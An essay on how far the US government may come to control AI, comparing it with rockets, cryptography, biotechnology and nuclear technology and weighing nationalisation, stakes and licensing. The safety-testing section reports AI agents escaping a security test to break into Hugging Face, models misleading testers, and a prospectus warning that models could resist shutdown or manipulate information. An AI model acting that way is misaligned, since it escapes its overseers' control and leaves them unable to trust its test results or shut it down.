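The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. Grogan puts Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $3 billion in May 2025. If the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have equaled almost 7 percent of that run rate. The share would have been 2 percent at the end of 2025, when the run rate was about $9 billion, and about 0.4 percent in May 2026, when Anthropic gave a figure of more than $47 billion.

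By comparison, Lockheed Martin made about 73 percent of its 2024 sales to the US government. Boeing, which also sells airliners, made roughly 40 percent. Leung found that few aerospace companies, even new ones, could survive without government contracts, although SpaceX has since come to depend on them less.

The Anthropic percentages leave out civilian agencies and sales through defence contractors, so the government's real share was probably higher. But it would have to be about 170 times higher to match Lockheed Martin's. Sales understate the government's power over a supplier, because the government can also tell its contractors to stop using the product.

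Research money has moved the same way. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. For 2024, Stanford University's AI Index counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI companies, while federal agencies outside defence budgeted roughly $3 billion for AI research. The private figure is more than thirty times larger, though it includes spending on buildings and marketing, and the federal figure omits military work. By contrast, the Defense Department paid for about three-quarters of all research and development in the American aircraft industry after 1945.

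### The answer depends on the part

Advanced chips and data centres are the part of AI most like rockets. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and officials can count and license them. Grogan collects estimates of training costs, which rise from about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI company xAI.

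Grogan doubts that the need for so much computing power will last. OpenAI used less computing power for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, and still got a better model. But developers are still ordering chips, which they also need for later training and for running their models. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade.

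The government was almost the only customer for early American rockets, whereas private companies buy most AI chips. American firms built those rockets at home, but the best chips depend on Taiwanese and Dutch companies, so Washington needs other governments to cooperate. Chips are also easier to smuggle than rockets, and customers abroad can rent them remotely.

Published methods and open weights are more like cryptography. DeepSeek, for example, published the techniques that made its V3 model so cheap to train, including a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or weights, at each step. Any laboratory with enough chips could copy the idea, and no export rule can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

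The legal parallel with cryptography is weaker than it looks. Bernstein's case covered only source code, and a model's weights are closer to object code because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would source code. A court could therefore protect a paper about a model and still let the government control the model itself. The largest open models also need costly equipment to run well, whereas Zimmermann's encryption program ran on a home computer. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, but a capable model might help an attacker as much as a defender.

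Open weights also make the government less dependent on AI suppliers. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Grogan points out that agencies can run them on isolated, classified networks without involving OpenAI. The supplier cannot withdraw such a model or object to how the military uses it. The government, which once tried to stop the publication of ciphers, might therefore welcome the publication of some weights. But foreign governments and criminals can use the models just as freely. Before the release, OpenAI tested this danger by training versions that would not refuse harmful requests, as an attacker might.

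In safety testing, AI most resembles biotechnology. At Asilomar, the scientists doing the risky work ranked its dangers and matched precautions to them, and AI companies do much the same in their safety frameworks. In both fields, the test can be dangerous. A biologist may have to make a virus more harmful to study it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a security test.

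But the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, and no agency pays enough of an AI company's bills to do that. Biologists could also breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, whereas nobody knows how to build a capable model that reliably stops working once it escapes. A model may also be harder to test, because it might mislead its testers. According to Common Dreams, the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned investors that the company's models could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information".

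As evidence came in, fears about engineered bacteria began to fade within about two years of Asilomar, while the AI incidents of 2026 gave people more reason to worry.

### What does the nuclear comparison add?

Writers on AI often compare it to nuclear technology, which Leung left out because it had too few uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works usually justify the comparison by saying that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, serve civilian and military purposes, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also point out large differences. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

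Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful anyway, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might well react the same way to an agreement that froze an American lead in AI. Strict security also failed to stop Soviet spies from obtaining the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and AI companies are unlikely to protect their designs any better.

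Several of the works treat chips as AI's version of uranium, a scarce material that governments can track. But Hatz also reports that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they emit no radiation. And anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, whereas someone who steals a bomb has only that one.

The works on domestic safety draw on nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. Some recommend requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. This would be stricter than the current American system, in which AI companies mostly set their own limits.

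The review is less helpful for predicting who will govern advanced AI. Hatz included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is not surprising that they contain some. She also counts it as a useful lesson when a nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI. That standard is reasonable for designing policy, but almost any comparison would meet it.

### Does the state always take control?

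Grogan makes the much bolder claim that every dual-use technology that substantially changes the power of states has been "brought under government authority in national security applications", and he expects the same for AI. His examples include nuclear technology, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

The history of aerospace mostly supports him. The government bought the first rockets, built GPS and still licenses private launches. Biology fits less well, because the United States gave up biological weapons and left much privately funded research outside its strictest rules.

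Cryptography is his weakest example. He describes it as having developed commercially before the government asserted control, but the NSA dominated the field until the 1970s and then lost that dominance. He also refers to demands for "mandatory key escrow", but the Clipper chip was officially voluntary, and Congress never required companies to keep spare keys.

Grogan admits that the government lost the practical fight over encryption, but says the government had already established the principle that it must have access. The record does not support this either, since even the 1994 wiretapping law made an exception for companies that do not hold the key. The NSA's secret methods gave it access to information, but no authority over the companies and academics who were making better encryption.

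Grogan's claim also depends heavily on the words "in national security applications". Any government decides what its own armed forces may use, from lorries to AI. Whether it can control what a company sells to everyone else is a harder question, and the record there is mixed.

Grogan's narrower forecast is more convincing. He expects classified AI to separate permanently from commercial AI, with different data and different rules. A similar split between NASA and the secret satellite programmes gave the government control over its own systems while private companies went on to build a satellite industry.

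### Takeover, gradual control or a private lead?

One forecast is that the government will take over AI as it took over nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for a takeover, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs, but his article is not evidence that one is coming. A takeover would require Congress and the president to accept that AI is mainly a weapon and to give up the economic advantages of private competition.

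Taking over the AI companies would also be extremely expensive. In 1946 the government already owned the factories that made nuclear bombs, but the Constitution would require it to pay for the AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion and Anthropic one of almost $2 trillion. Many of the staff could leave after a takeover.

Buying a small stake is more plausible. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the president told *TIME* "I might" when asked about doing so. His model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the valuation the company wants. A stake on the Intel terms would give the public part of the profits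 but little say in how the company behaves.

Other kinds of ownership could give the government more influence. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety, even if it owned little of the company. Its main example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. During the First World War, the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make nitrates for explosives. Henry Ford offered to take over the site in 1921, but the plan failed in Congress, and the authority later used the dam to supply cheap electricity. Kim sees this as a precedent for public control of computing capacity. The government could build its own data centres without seizing a private company, but it would need to buy the same scarce chips that private companies use.

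A second possibility is that the government gains control gradually, through licences, contracts and safety rules. This is roughly what Leung expects. It would happen only if companies keep needing something the government can refuse, and politicians stay worried enough to refuse it. Satellite manufacturers are the closest precedent. They sold to private customers, but Congress could still stop them from using Chinese rockets. For AI, the first condition holds for chips but much less for finished models, since no federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing one. Common Dreams calls on Congress to introduce such a licence, along with independent testing and liability rules. It argues that compensation afterwards cannot remedy a catastrophe.

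The third forecast is that companies will keep the lead. Chesterman thinks AI is already moving economic and political power away from governments. All but three of the dozens of important models that Stanford's index tracked in 2022 came from industry. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs now take jobs in industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. Governments also fear that strict rules would drive the work abroad. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes private leadership and points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control. That is a fair warning against panic, though some of those calls led to sensible rules, such as the requirement to show that an airliner is safe.

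Chesterman compares the technology companies to the East India Company, which once had its own army. But the comparison also supports a forecast that governments will take control, because the British Parliament regulated the company more and more strictly from 1773, and the Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858.

The last two forecasts could both be right. Biotechnology companies do much of the important research and raise their own money, but they cannot sell a medicine until the FDA approves it. AI companies could likewise stay ahead of the government in research and still need its permission to release a model. Knowing who has the money and talent to build AI therefore doesn't settle who can stop a company from selling it.

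### Is AI too different for precedent to help?

Hatz notes that arguing from history is problematic because nobody can rerun the past under a different policy, and because the development of nuclear weapons is a single case. Three American technologies are only a slightly better sample, and Leung chose them partly because they had already matured.

AI also seems to be moving faster than the older technologies. The argument over commercial encryption lasted more than twenty years, while AI companies now release new models every few months. Chesterman describes a dilemma that David Collingridge identified in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government could control it easily but does not know enough about the harms. By the time it knows enough, control has become difficult and expensive. AI might pass from the first stage to the second very quickly.

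But getting Congress to agree was usually the slowest part of the older disputes. Officials who already had legal powers could act quickly, as when Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Rapid progress may therefore shift power from Congress to the president without necessarily freeing companies from the government. Chesterman himself recommends looking back, because people who concentrate on the latest release tend to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones.

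The amount of private capital is also new. Apollo cost $25.4 billion, or roughly $200 billion in today's prices. Anthropic's reported commitments are more than twice that, and it cannot cancel about 80 percent of them. Spread evenly over ten years, that 80 percent comes to about $41 billion a year, close to the company's run rate in May. Common Dreams argues that such commitments give a company a powerful reason to resist any pause in its work. They also make it more vulnerable to the government, because it could not afford to lose a licence for long and could not easily move its data centres abroad.

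The most serious objection is that AI may take over much of the research into AI. In the older cases scientists had influence partly because their skills were scarce, and a company whose systems did most of the research would have less reason to listen to its staff. It might also get far ahead of its competitors before officials understood what had happened. None of the three histories offers evidence about a technology that does its own research. The best reply is that even an automated laboratory would need chips and electricity, and the time it takes to supply them would give the government a chance to intervene. The strength of that reply depends on how much computing power each improvement needs. If Grogan is right that better methods can replace more chips, the government would lose much of the control that makes AI resemble aerospace.
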